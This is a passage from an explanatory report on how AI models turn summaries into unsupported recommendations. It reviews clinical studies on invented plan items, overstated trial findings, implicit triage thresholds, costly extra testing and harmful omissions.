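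This result is a problem for anyone who wants to judge advice by outcomes alone. Nobody will run a trial of 86,000 people for every kind of recommendation a model can make. Developers will usually have to ask experts whether the advice was sound given what the clinician knew, which is close to asking whether the evidence supported it. A good result would also apply mainly to the model tested. Penda designed AI Consult so that another model could replace GPT-4o. A better model might well help patients more, but its developers would need new data to show it.

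### Leaving the decision to a professional

The view that professionals should decide depends on their being good at telling useful suggestions from bad ones, not on the model being right most of the time. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinician named Njeri who referred a child to a specialist after AI Consult checked her notes. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri says. A summary-only rule would have allowed the software to list the relevant signs but not to suggest the referral.

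Clinicians also have information that the software lacks, such as how ill the patient looks and which tests the clinic can perform. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult on the principle that clinicians have the final say, and Mikhail reports that Microsoft calls its system a complement to doctors. Clinicians may also learn from the suggestions. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and hardly changed among those who could not. All 36 clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it improved their care, though 21 others did not answer.

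In a military headquarters, the same argument relies on the commander's responsibility for any plan they approve, whoever or whatever drafted it. Staffs have always prepared plans that commanders reject. With more options, a commander may find a better plan, which is part of the appeal of the US Air Force's planning experiments with AI. The ICRC accepts part of this argument in its position on targeting software.

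A bank could argue that its licensed advisers are responsible for what they tell clients, even if a model wrote the first draft. Its compliance department could add that an officer can dismiss a false alarm about a payment in a few minutes, whereas failing to flag a suspicious payment may let a criminal move money. The threshold for raising an alarm should therefore be low, and a model that flags only what it can prove would flag too few payments.

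A simple calculation shows what all these arguments depend on. Let g be the share of a model's suggestions that are good, and let a and b be the shares of good and bad suggestions that the professional accepts. Each good suggestion accepted brings a benefit B, each bad one accepted does harm H, and checking any suggestion costs c. The average value of a suggestion is then

g × a × B − (1 − g) × b × H − c

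Suppose half the suggestions are bad, and that accepting a good one does 1 unit of good and accepting a bad one does 1 unit of harm. A professional who accepts 80% of the good suggestions and 10% of the bad ones gains 0.40 − 0.05, or 0.35 per suggestion, not counting the time spent checking. Even a mediocre model is then worth having. A professional who accepts 80% of both gains nothing and still spends time checking. If a bad suggestion does four times as much harm as a good one does good, as it might in a decision to attack, accepting only 20% of the bad ones cancels the benefit of accepting 80% of the good ones.

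Penda's experience suggests that the amount of advice a model gives affects how much work it takes to check and how well clinicians check it. In early testing, AI Consult raised so many alerts that clinicians could begin to ignore them, so Penda set a higher threshold for interrupting. Its developers wanted the tool to usually stay in the background. AI Consult is therefore better evidence for selective advice than for letting a model make suggestions freely.

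Penda also pressed its clinicians to act on the advice. In the first month they often left red alerts unresolved, although Penda had reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. Managers then coached the clinicians and showed each of them how their rate of visits ending with an unresolved red alert compared with their colleagues' rates. The share of visits ending that way fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. The pressure seems to have helped, but it makes the clinicians' independence less secure, because someone whose manager counts ignored alerts has a reason to follow a bad one.

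### Where the four views disagree

Much of the disagreement between the four views is about facts, including how often, and by how much, models' recommendations go beyond their evidence. If this seldom happens, an evidence rule would block few recommendations and professionals would have few bad suggestions to catch. If it is common, models could get good results on average even though many of their recommendations were poorly founded.

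The case also depends on whether unsupported advice does more harm than no advice. People who favor judging recommendations by results expect that withholding advice will leave more people untreated or treated wrongly. Supporters of restrictions expect that giving it will lead to more unnecessary treatment, bad investments and wrongful attacks. The answer may differ by field because some mistakes are easier to correct than others. A clinic can often see a patient again the next week, but a commander cannot reverse a strike.

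Leaving decisions to professionals is safe only if they catch bad suggestions, and studies of how people rely on machines can test whether they do. If professionals accept bad suggestions almost as readily as good ones, holding them legally responsible will assign blame but prevent little harm.

An evidence rule is attractive only if developers can enforce it without giving up too much coverage or speed. Penda's decision trees tied advice closely to guidelines but covered few conditions. If software could check the basis of each recommendation for the full range of cases, and quickly enough to use while a patient waits, the results-based objection to an evidence rule would be much weaker. Supporters of a summary-only rule would still object, because they want people to make the value judgements.

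## How a summary turns into a recommendation

A summary can turn into a recommendation in several ways. The user may ask for a plan, or the model may fill a gap in the record with a plausible instruction. The model may also drop the limits on a finding, state cautious advice firmly, or apply a threshold for acting that nobody gave it. Researchers have documented all of these, but in separate studies with different models and tasks, so nobody can yet say which is most common.

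### Requests and templates that call for a plan

Doctors often write up a visit as a SOAP note, whose four parts are subjective (what the patient reports), objective (findings from examinations and tests), assessment (the diagnosis) and plan (what to do next). When a model drafts the note from a transcript, the template has a heading for the plan even if the doctor didn't mention a plan.

Some developers design the model to recommend a plan. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes software that writes the first two parts of the note from a conversation with a patient, then formulates a diagnosis and a plan, and finally rewrites the note as a message to the patient.

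Other developers want only a record of what the doctor said. A prompt in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) forbids stock phrases such as "continue to monitor" unless they came up in the conversation, and counts advice that nobody discussed as fabricated, even if it is plausible. The prompt in *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026) tells the model to write "No information provided" under any heading that lacks support. These instructions show that developers expect the problem, but not how often it occurs.

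In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) describe 18 experiments in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote notes on the same 25 primary-care consultations. Doctors compared all 12,999 sentences in the notes with the transcripts and found that 191 (1.47%) had no basis in them. They judged that 84 of these, or about one for every five notes, could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The plan section of the notes had the largest share of these major errors (21%), and some errors there contradicted what the doctor had said.

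An invented item in a plan is especially hard to spot. The plan is supposed to record what the doctor decided, so "refer to cardiology" reads as the doctor's own instruction. A colleague who was not at the visit has no reason to suspect that a model added it.

Asgari and colleagues did not test whether the heading causes these errors, which would require comparing notes that differ only in whether they include it. One of their later prompts allowed only headings for the problem, history, examination and comments, and GPT-4 still made two major errors of this kind in 25 notes. Their experiments do show that the way the software builds a note affects the number of major errors. There were 25 when the software extracted a list of facts before writing, a step meant to help, and 4 with a structured prompt that skipped it. GPT-4 is now far behind current models, and the starting prompts came from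 a product that the researchers were developing, so these rates are weak evidence about the notes doctors receive today.

A question, like a template, can require a recommendation. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. They noticed that the systems overstated more when asked which of two methods "appears more promising and why". The wording implies that one method is better, and the system may leave out qualifications to justify its choice. This observation comes from reading the reports, not from a controlled comparison of questions.

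### Filling gaps in the record

Even when no one asks for advice, a model may add it if documents of the same kind usually include it. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a heart clinic that used software to draft notes from conversations. After a patient described their history of cancer, the draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". A description of past illness is no basis for that advice, though continuing may well have been right for the patient.

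A similar error appeared in GPT-4's summaries of intensive-care records. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* found four invented statements, two of which were instructions to stop certain drugs "after ICU discharge". The evaluators judged all four to be of minor clinical importance. The other two models invented nothing, but they also left out more, so they had fewer chances to make a mistake.

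An invented fact can also lead to a recommendation later. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, a model extracted clues from interview notes. It sometimes inferred that a patient had already received a psychiatric diagnosis or treatment when the notes described only persistent symptoms. If a doctor or another program then advised a stronger drug because earlier treatment had failed, the advice would follow sensibly from the patient's record, but that treatment might never have happened. Evaluators could not verify 30.2% of the clues that the model drew from the original Korean notes, or 13.4% of those from English translations. This suggests that the model filled more gaps, or made more mistakes, in Korean, which it handled less well.

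Telling a model to use only its source does not reliably prevent this. In *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for three audiences: healthcare providers, patients, and the insurers and others who pay for care. The prompts described each audience's decisions, but they also prohibited outside information and required the models to acknowledge missing data. One annotator rated 51 of the summaries 1 (a clear violation), 2 or 3 (fully faithful) on six measures. The lowest average was 1.55, for avoiding claims that went beyond the trial data, which means at least 45% of the rated summaries received a 1 on that measure.

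This finding is less firm than the size of the benchmark suggests, because it rests on one annotator's ratings of 51 summaries. A program scored all 1,800 summaries by estimating whether the trial record implied each sentence, but its scores did not correlate with the annotator's ratings of unsupported claims (−0.06). Williams also did not count recommendations, such as advice to prescribe a drug, separately from other unsupported claims, such as an explanation of how the drug works.

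### Dropping the limits on a finding

A trial result applies to certain patients, at a certain dose, for a certain time. Peters and Chin-Yee cite a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. The researchers concluded that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients. It omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index. Although the summary doesn't tell doctors to prescribe the drug, it could easily lead a doctor who believes it to do so.

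Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They looked for three kinds of broadening: turning a result about particular people into a generic claim, turning the past tense into the present ("lowered" into "lowers"), and turning a description into advice. Two researchers classified the texts. A third, who did not know which texts were summaries, checked 100 of them and largely agreed. The study measured faithfulness to the original text, so some of the broader claims may have had good evidence elsewhere.

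Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the abstracts. Six of the ten models drew broad conclusions significantly more often than the abstracts did. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models.

For full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). An odds ratio can make a difference sound larger than it is. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, the same ratio would put the models at about 55%. That gap is still large, though press officers and journalists might have done worse than these experts,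 who were writing for other experts.

An instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models that received it, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. The table shows the share of summaries with a broad conclusion for 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already had one.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
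| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Little of this broadening was advice. The main tables break the changes down by type only for the four older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2). Depending on the model and prompt, these models turned description into advice in 0.5% to 5% of abstracts, and advice into description in 2% to 5%. Across all the published conditions, 40 of 1,600 summaries turned description into advice and 58 did the reverse. Changes towards advice outnumbered changes away from it only when the prompt asked for accuracy (17 against 13), and that difference is small enough to be chance.

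Even these counts may be too high. In one of the published examples of a shift to advice, a procedure that "was safe and could be performed successfully" became "a safe and effective treatment option", which many readers would call a broader description rather than advice. The study is therefore strong evidence that the models of 2023 to 2025 overstated findings, but weak evidence that they turned findings into advice. The newer models overstated findings more often, but the main tables do not show whether they also gave more advice.

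Singha Roy and colleagues tested newer models on a related but different task, in which the systems chose their own sources and combined many of them into a report. For each main conclusion in a report, a language model gathered evidence for and against it from the documents the report cited, then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more meant the conclusion was materially stronger or broader than the evidence.

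Across four sets of questions, 23–32% of conclusions from OpenAI's two GPT-5.6 models scored 3 or more, compared with 45–60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, because a person who scored a sample of the same conclusions agreed with only 62% of the scoring model's scores of 3 or more. Still, newer models clearly continue to overstate conclusions. The Claude models' advantage from 2025 also did not carry over to this task, so a model that summarises one abstract faithfully may be a poor choice for combining twenty abstracts.

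Some of the overstated conclusions were recommendations. One report on how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones concluded that protection for old knowledge "should be soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although the cited documents included evidence that freezing parts of a model can work. A system given the full documents and told to match its claims to the evidence listed freezing among the options.

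One reason for the overstatement is that the systems rarely read their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. They worked mostly from search results, which may leave out the limitations that appear in the body of a paper. Singha Roy and colleagues then supplied the full documents, the instructions, or both. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more changed as follows:

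| What the system received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The instructions helped most when the model had the evidence it needed to follow them, since it cannot report a limitation that is missing from the text it receives.

### Turning conditional advice into firm advice

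A model can also make a source's advice stronger than it was. Suppose a guideline suggests a repeat colonoscopy after three years but rates the suggestion weak. If the model writes "The patient should have a colonoscopy in three years," it gets the procedure and timing right but leaves out the panel's view that the patient could reasonably decline.

When Maida and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, it usually got the content right but worded most weak recommendations too firmly. Across strong and weak recommendations, 74.6% of its answers were suitably worded. That share was 90.2% for recommendations with high- or moderate-quality evidence and 44.4% for those with low-quality evidence. The published counts for these two groups add up to one more answer than the total, a discrepancy too small to matter.

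The wording of the question may be part of the cause. Maida and colleagues asked for a single answer, "the most appropriate management approach", without mentioning how certain it should be. They then repeated all 59 cases and instructed the model to consider the strength of each recommendation and the quality of its evidence, and to word its answer accordingly. The share of suitably worded answers rose to 94.9% (56 of 59). Even if all three remaining failures concerned weak recommendations, the model worded 12 of the 15 weak ones suitably, up from 5.

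The improvement shows that GPT-5.2 could produce the more careful wording but often didn't unless asked. Hedging every answer would probably not have scored as well, because most of the recommendations were strong and the judges were supposed to check that the wording matched their strength.

The study tested only one model and took only one answer per prompt, although the same prompt can produce different answers. The researchers wrote the cases from the guideline's recommendations, so the guideline had an answer for every case, but it often has none for real patients. The new prompt also told the model what the judges would be looking for. The 94.9% therefore shows what a model can do when a doctor knows what to ask for, and is weak evidence about the answers doctors get from ordinary questions.

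### Applying an unstated threshold

Some recommendations depend less on wording than on how likely a problem must be to justify action. This threshold depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary visit, so the same probability can justify either sending a caller to hospital or telling them to wait. Advice such as "see your doctor tomorrow" implies a threshold without stating it.

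In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) set out to measure such hidden choices, using written cases from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI. In that test, the service failed to send more than half of the patients with clear emergencies to an emergency department. It told people with life-threatening conditions, such as a severe complication of diabetes, to seek care within a day or two.

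Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, what the patient should do. From the two sets of answers, they worked out the probability threshold that best explained each model's advice, and therefore how much more weight that advice gave to a missed emergency than to an unnecessary visit. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each with three amounts of reasoning.

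The models were good at ranking cases by urgency. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, they gave the emergency the higher probability 95–99% of the time, depending on the model. They differed much more in when they advised going to hospital. ChatGPT Health had advised it for 48% of emergencies and about 10% of other patients. The other models that Yamin and colleagues compared with it did so for 94–100% of emergencies and 12–28% of other patients. The probability thresholds implied by this advice varied between models and with the amount of reasoning. A hospital that switched to a new model could therefore unintentionally change its policy on who needs emergency care.

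When the researchers told each model in plain language how bad a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary visit, most models changed their advice in the requested direction. The Claude models changed theirs less than requested, and some smaller models without reasoning hardly changed theirs. When GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, was told that missed emergencies were five or ten times worse, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

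A lower threshold alone would not normally have that effect, because it should send more patients of both kinds to hospital. Some of the original advice must therefore have been inconsistent with the model's own probabilities. Yamin and colleagues accept this. ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same low rate of unnecessary referrals. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself, because the version in the original study was no longer available and OpenAI had not disclosed its instructions.

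The main comparison also covers few distinct emergencies. It had 64 emergency cases, but the original researchers wrote each scenario in 16 versions with different details, such as the patient's race and sex. If every emergency appeared in all 16 versions, there were only four emergency scenarios. A larger set counted urgent cases as emergencies even when doctors were unsure whether the patient needed a hospital, and the models ranked those less well (88–94%).

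Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often patients needed emergency care. If a model gives a probability of 0.05 when the true figure is 0.30, and still recommends hospital, it will look extremely cautious even if its advice is ordinary. The implied thresholds describe how a model's advice relates to its stated probabilities, but they do not prove that the model weighs one harm against another as a person would. The effect on the patient is the same either way, because the advice depends on a value judgement that neither the patient nor a doctor made.

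### Known and suspected causes

Experiments have established some of the immediate causes. When researchers change only the prompt and the advice changes, the prompt caused the difference. Such experiments are good evidence that unstated priorities and vague questions contribute to unsupported recommendations, and that access to the full sources reduces overstatement. Randomness in a model's choice of words also contributes. Developers can adjust it with a setting called temperature, and Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

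A request for accuracy backfired for Peters and Chin-Yee, though similar requests helped in the 2026 studies. One possible reason is that an instruction to match the wording to the evidence gives a model something specific to do, while "do not introduce any inaccuracies" does not. But the models and tasks also differed, and nobody has compared the two instructions directly. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they say this remains untested.

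The deeper causes are conjecture. After learning from a large body of text, most chatbots go through further training in which people rate their answers. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may prefer confident, broadly useful answers to careful ones full of conditions, which would teach models to sound sure. They cite studies in which such training made models more helpful but also more overconfident. They also point to ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a preview and which overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence, because one model can differ from the others for many reasons. A proper test would compare the same model before and after the training.

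Scientists often generalise beyond their own results, and models may also have learned to do this from scientists' writing. This could explain why models overstate findings at all, but not why they did so more than the experts at NEJM Journal Watch.

Scoring that rewards guessing may be another cause. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing and none by abstaining. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would lose 0.4 points on average (0.3 − 0.7), and abstaining would be better. Developers who choose between models by their scores on tests without this penalty will tend to favour those that guess.

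The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to questions with a known answer. A model that learns to guess a date might also learn to guess a treatment, or the two habits might be largely unrelated. To find out, developers could train two copies of a model, penalise wrong answers in only one, and count how often each recommends something its sources do not support.

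## Clinical recommendations: unneeded care and missed care

A model that advises on a patient's care can recommend a test, referral or drug that the patient does not need, or leave out one that the patient needs. A model that recommends less will usually miss more needed care, so anyone who wants to restrict recommendations has to know which mistake does more harm. Since late 2025 researchers have measured both kinds of mistake, mostly by grading written plans rather than following patients.

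### Plans that cost three times as much

In October 2026 the journal NEJM AI published a study comparing the care that models recommended with the care that doctors had planned for the same patients. Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel led the study, which Stanford Health Policy describes in *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). The researchers took 200 anonymous notes from outpatient and emergency visits in the United States, gave 24 AI systems the information about each patient, and had each system write a care plan. Other language models then listed the orders in the AI and physician plans. The researchers priced every test and referral at the 2026 rates of Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people.

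The 20 general-purpose models produced plans that cost an average of $314 a visit, against $97 for the physicians' plans, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). Averages ranged from $209 for the cheapest system to $599 for the most expensive, so even the cheapest system's plans cost more than twice as much as the physicians'. Tests made up $176 of the models' total and $71 of the physicians', which explains a little under half of the gap. Extra referrals to specialists explain most of the rest. The models also recommended nearly twice as many new drugs. Systems built specifically for medicine did not recommend less care than the general-purpose models.

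The extra tests were concentrated in the 133 of 200 visits (66.5%) where the doctor had ordered no tests. The AI plans added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, depending on the model. The most common additions were a blood count, a broad panel of blood chemistry, and tests of long-term blood sugar, thyroid function and cholesterol. A doctor could order any of these for almost anyone, so the models were probably adding them routinely and not because of a particular finding in the note. Aran says that the systems "add tests by default". Telling the models to be cost-conscious, or even extremely unwilling to spend money, lowered the cost, but not to the physicians' level.

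### What the doctor knew

The physicians' plans are an imperfect standard. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included tests or other orders that the physician had omitted. The others were not necessarily wrong, because guidelines do not cover every decision.

The treating doctor also had information that the models did not. A note may omit that the patient looked well, had a normal blood count last month or did not want more tests. An extra test that is reasonable based on the note can therefore be pointless for the actual patient. Before proposing a new blood test, a model could ask, at no cost, whether the patient has had one recently. The study compared documented plans, so any test that a doctor ordered but did not write down would also make the doctors' care look cheaper than it was.

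Another study, published the same month in Annals of Internal Medicine, found much more restraint. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that Israeli researchers gave six models hundreds of scenarios based on Choosing Wisely, a campaign against care of little value. The models advised against unnecessary care in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advised against necessary care in only 0.6%. They did worse where doctors disagree. They recommended a needless electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients. They also recommended a needless ultrasound in 42.8% of cases involving small thyroid lumps found by chance. Rates of unnecessary testing ranged from below 10% to 80%, depending on the chatbot.

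The two studies' results may differ because their tasks do. Each Choosing Wisely scenario centres on a kind of care that a well-known campaign has warned against, and a model can learn that warning from the medical literature. A model that writes a whole plan has to determine how much care to include, and no published list warns against a blood count for one particular patient. If this explanation is right, a model could call a test unnecessary when asked about it and still include it in a plan. Researchers could test this by giving the same models both tasks for the same patients.

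### Harm from leaving things out

The cost study says little about care that the models failed to recommend. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that counts both mistakes. It uses 100 cases in ten specialties, based on questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists about real patients. Eight models proposed good and bad actions for every case, such as ordering a urine test or starting a certain antibiotic, and 4,249 actions remained after the researchers merged duplicates. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9 by whether its benefits outweighed its harms. The rating determines how the benchmark scores a model's plan:

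| Physicians' rating | Model recommends the action | Model leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 (appropriate) | Correct | Harm of omission |
| 4 to 6 (uncertain) | No harm counted | No harm counted |
| 1 to 3 (inappropriate) | Harm of commission | Correct |

Ratings further from 5 mean more serious harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme harm rating.

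In the 2025 version, which tested 31 models, the worst model made at least one potentially severe error in 22.2% of cases and the best in about 9%. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors. In the updated 2026 version, the range was 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model did, although no real doctor would have done nothing for all of these patients.

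Part of the imbalance between omissions and wrong advice comes from the benchmark. In the 2025 version, omissions made up 76.6% of the models' severe errors, but they also made up 63.9% for a control that chose actions at random. Omissions were only 50.2% of errors of all severities, so the milder errors were slightly more often bad recommendations than missing ones.

The scoring was also strict. The program that compared each plan with the list of actions often marked an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Wu and colleagues add that many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which both models and generalist doctors may have left out because spelling them out seemed unnecessary. A doctor reading the plan might well arrange a follow-up visit without a reminder. A missing test for a dangerous disease is more worrying, because a doctor who hasn't thought of the disease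 will not notice that the test is absent.

The benchmark also counts very little of the unneeded care that the NEJM AI study priced. A routine blood panel that does no obvious good or harm would usually get a rating of 4 to 6, so a model could add one to every plan without being penalized for harm. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many wasteful actions fall into this middle category, and they deliberately left out cost. The same model could therefore look wasteful in the NEJM AI study and safe on the benchmark.

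The 2025 version did report a separate measure of restraint, the share of recommendations rated appropriate among those that physicians had rated either appropriate or uncertain. It ranged from 44.6% to 69.3%. The most restrained model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was also the least complete. It recommended all the important actions in only 28.2% of cases, while the most complete system did so in 67.1%. Across 176 single models and combinations of models, more restrained systems tended to be less complete (a correlation of −0.69), and safety was highest at moderate levels of restraint. Models that suggested very little caused harm through what they missed.

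Ten internal medicine physicians answered 30 of the same cases. They could search the internet and medical references but not use AI. Their restraint was no different from the models', and the average model scored 15.6 percentage points higher on completeness. Unlike the treating physicians in the NEJM AI study, these doctors had only the written case. The similar restraint suggests that the treating physicians ordered less partly because they knew more about the patient. Ten doctors are too few to establish this, and doctors may hold back less on a puzzling case than at a routine visit.

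### Vague answers about preventive care

A model can also discuss the right test without telling the person whether to have it. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) compared the answers of 35 models with all 142 recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that grades screening tests, counselling and preventive drugs. The panel recommends 54 of the services, advises against 22, leaves 8 to the judgement of doctor and patient, and finds the evidence insufficient for the other 58. For each recommendation, a simulated user from the relevant group asked for advice. One was a 70-year-old man who had smoked and asked whether to have a scan for a swollen aorta, the body's main artery.

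The best model agreed with the panel in 66.9% of tests in 2025 and 87.8% in 2026, while the worst agreed in 45.2% and 50.4%. Most disagreements occurred because the models avoided a definite statement. Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main reason, at least for the best models. When the researchers asked for a grade on the panel's own scale, the highest score in 2026 was 94.4%, and when they asked for step-by-step reasoning before ordinary advice, the best agreement was 96.0%. In the original question, the user wanted only "non-binding, hypothetical advice", which might have encouraged vague answers, but removing those words did not change the best model's score.

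A vague answer can lead to missed care or unneeded care, depending on what the panel recommends. If the former smoker is told only to discuss the scan with his doctor, he may never have it, and a dangerous swelling may go unnoticed. Someone who gets the same answer about a service the panel advises against may go ahead with it. For the 58 services without enough evidence, the correct answer is that nobody knows whether the service does more good than harm. This is still abstention, but it includes a reason, so the user learns more than from "ask your doctor."

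A language model graded these answers twice, and no person checked them. The two sets of grades agreed closely, but the model could have misread vague wording the same way both times. The improvement from 2025 to 2026 is large enough that it is probably real, but the exact percentages are less certain.

Models also reproduce some of doctors' habits when they prioritize preventive services. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) had seven models set priorities for two patients from an earlier survey of physicians. Several models were more consistent and more selective than the physicians. But the physicians had given too little priority to lifestyle changes, which can be highly effective, and the models gave them even less. A short list from a model may therefore omit lifestyle advice that the patient may not get from a doctor either.

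### The same patient with a different person asking

The NEJM AI plans contained too much, and the preventive-care answers often made too few firm recommendations. One possible reason is that models respond differently to requests that look like a clinician's and requests that look like a patient's. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a November audit of mental-health advice, compared the two directly using 19 cases, each written in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a carer describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. A question followed each case, either a general one about what the model would recommend or one about a single kind of treatment, such as drugs or therapy. The 41 models gave 35,055 answers.

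The clearest difference was in recommendations of lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. When the question was general, models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to carers and 18% of answers to patients. When the question was about drugs, the figures were 91%, 83% and 79%. The models could recommend the drug, but most patients would have had to ask about medication to hear of it.

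The advice also varied with who was asking. Models told carers and patients to consult a professional in 95% of answers, and clinicians in 66%. When they mentioned lisdexamfetamine to clinicians, they gave a dose in 70 of 240 cases, compared with 4 of 265 for everyone else. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, they suggested adding an antipsychotic drug in about 84% of answers to clinicians and 13–19% of answers to others.

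Some of this is sensible, because a patient cannot prescribe the drug and has little use for a dose, though they may want to know that an approved drug exists. Besides the person asking, the versions also differed in content and style. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in the clipped style of a medical record, while the patient's version described symptoms in casual, misspelled prose. Without a diagnosis of binge-eating disorder, it is reasonable to suggest an assessment before a drug. To isolate the effect of the person's role, researchers would need a version in which the patient states a doctor's diagnosis.

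The audit also looked for treatments that the models recommended but rated poorly. In a separate test, 29 of the models rated long lists of treatments from −3 (harmful or clearly wrong) to +3 (excellent) as a first choice for each case. Of the 777 options that models commonly suggested when asked about one kind of treatment, 136 had a negative average rating, compared with 8 of the 239 that they commonly suggested in answer to the general question. Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, is an extreme example. Models suggested it for obsessive-compulsive disorder in 95% of answers to a question about procedures and in 13% of answers to the general question, but rated it −1.8. The models usually named a procedure even though the question about procedures allowed "no" as an answer.

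Most of these suggestions do not count as unsupported, because the models attached conditions. Of the 408 answers that mentioned deep brain stimulation for this disorder, 382 limited it to illness that had not responded to other treatment. But a patient who skims the answer may remember the operation and forget that it is a last resort. Flathers and colleagues set no correct answers, since experts often disagree about mental-health treatment, so the audit shows what models recommend but not how often they are wrong.

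### An invented fact and the wrong operation

A model that follows a guideline correctly can still recommend the wrong treatment if it misreads a fact about the patient. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) gave models the records of 80 patients with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Doctors can replace the valve in open surgery or insert a new one through a thin tube. A team of specialists in Berlin had already chosen one of these treatments for each patient.

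One patient was a 56-year-old man with high blood pressure and no other illness that affected the choice. A standard formula put his risk of dying from surgery at 0.55%, and the specialists chose surgery. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, received his medical reports and a summary of the relevant guideline, and recommended the tube. It wrote that he was at high surgical risk because of "severe frailty" and "previous cardiac surgery", but he was not frail and had never had heart surgery.

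The guideline does list the tube as the preferred option for people at high surgical risk, so the advice would have been right for the patient the model described. A reviewer who checked the advice only against the guideline would have found no mistake. To catch the error, the reviewer would also have had to compare the two invented facts with the man's record.

Long records seem to have caused much of the difficulty. When the models worked from the original reports, their best agreement with the specialists, corrected for chance, was 0.22 out of a possible 1. It rose to 0.63 when physicians first wrote a short summary of the relevant facts and the researchers added the guideline. But someone has to write that summary, and saving doctors such work is one of the main reasons to use a model. All the models in the study are now old, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems.

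Errors of this kind may be rare even in older models. Dehdab, Afat and colleagues (2026), in *When AI joins the table*, reviewed GPT-4o's advice for 138 patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a group of rare cancers, and found four cases of invented or false statements. In one, the model recommended postoperative radiotherapy as if the patient had already had surgery. Ordinary shortcomings were far more common. For example, the order or timing of treatment was wrong in 23% of cases.

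### From an unneeded test to an unneeded treatment

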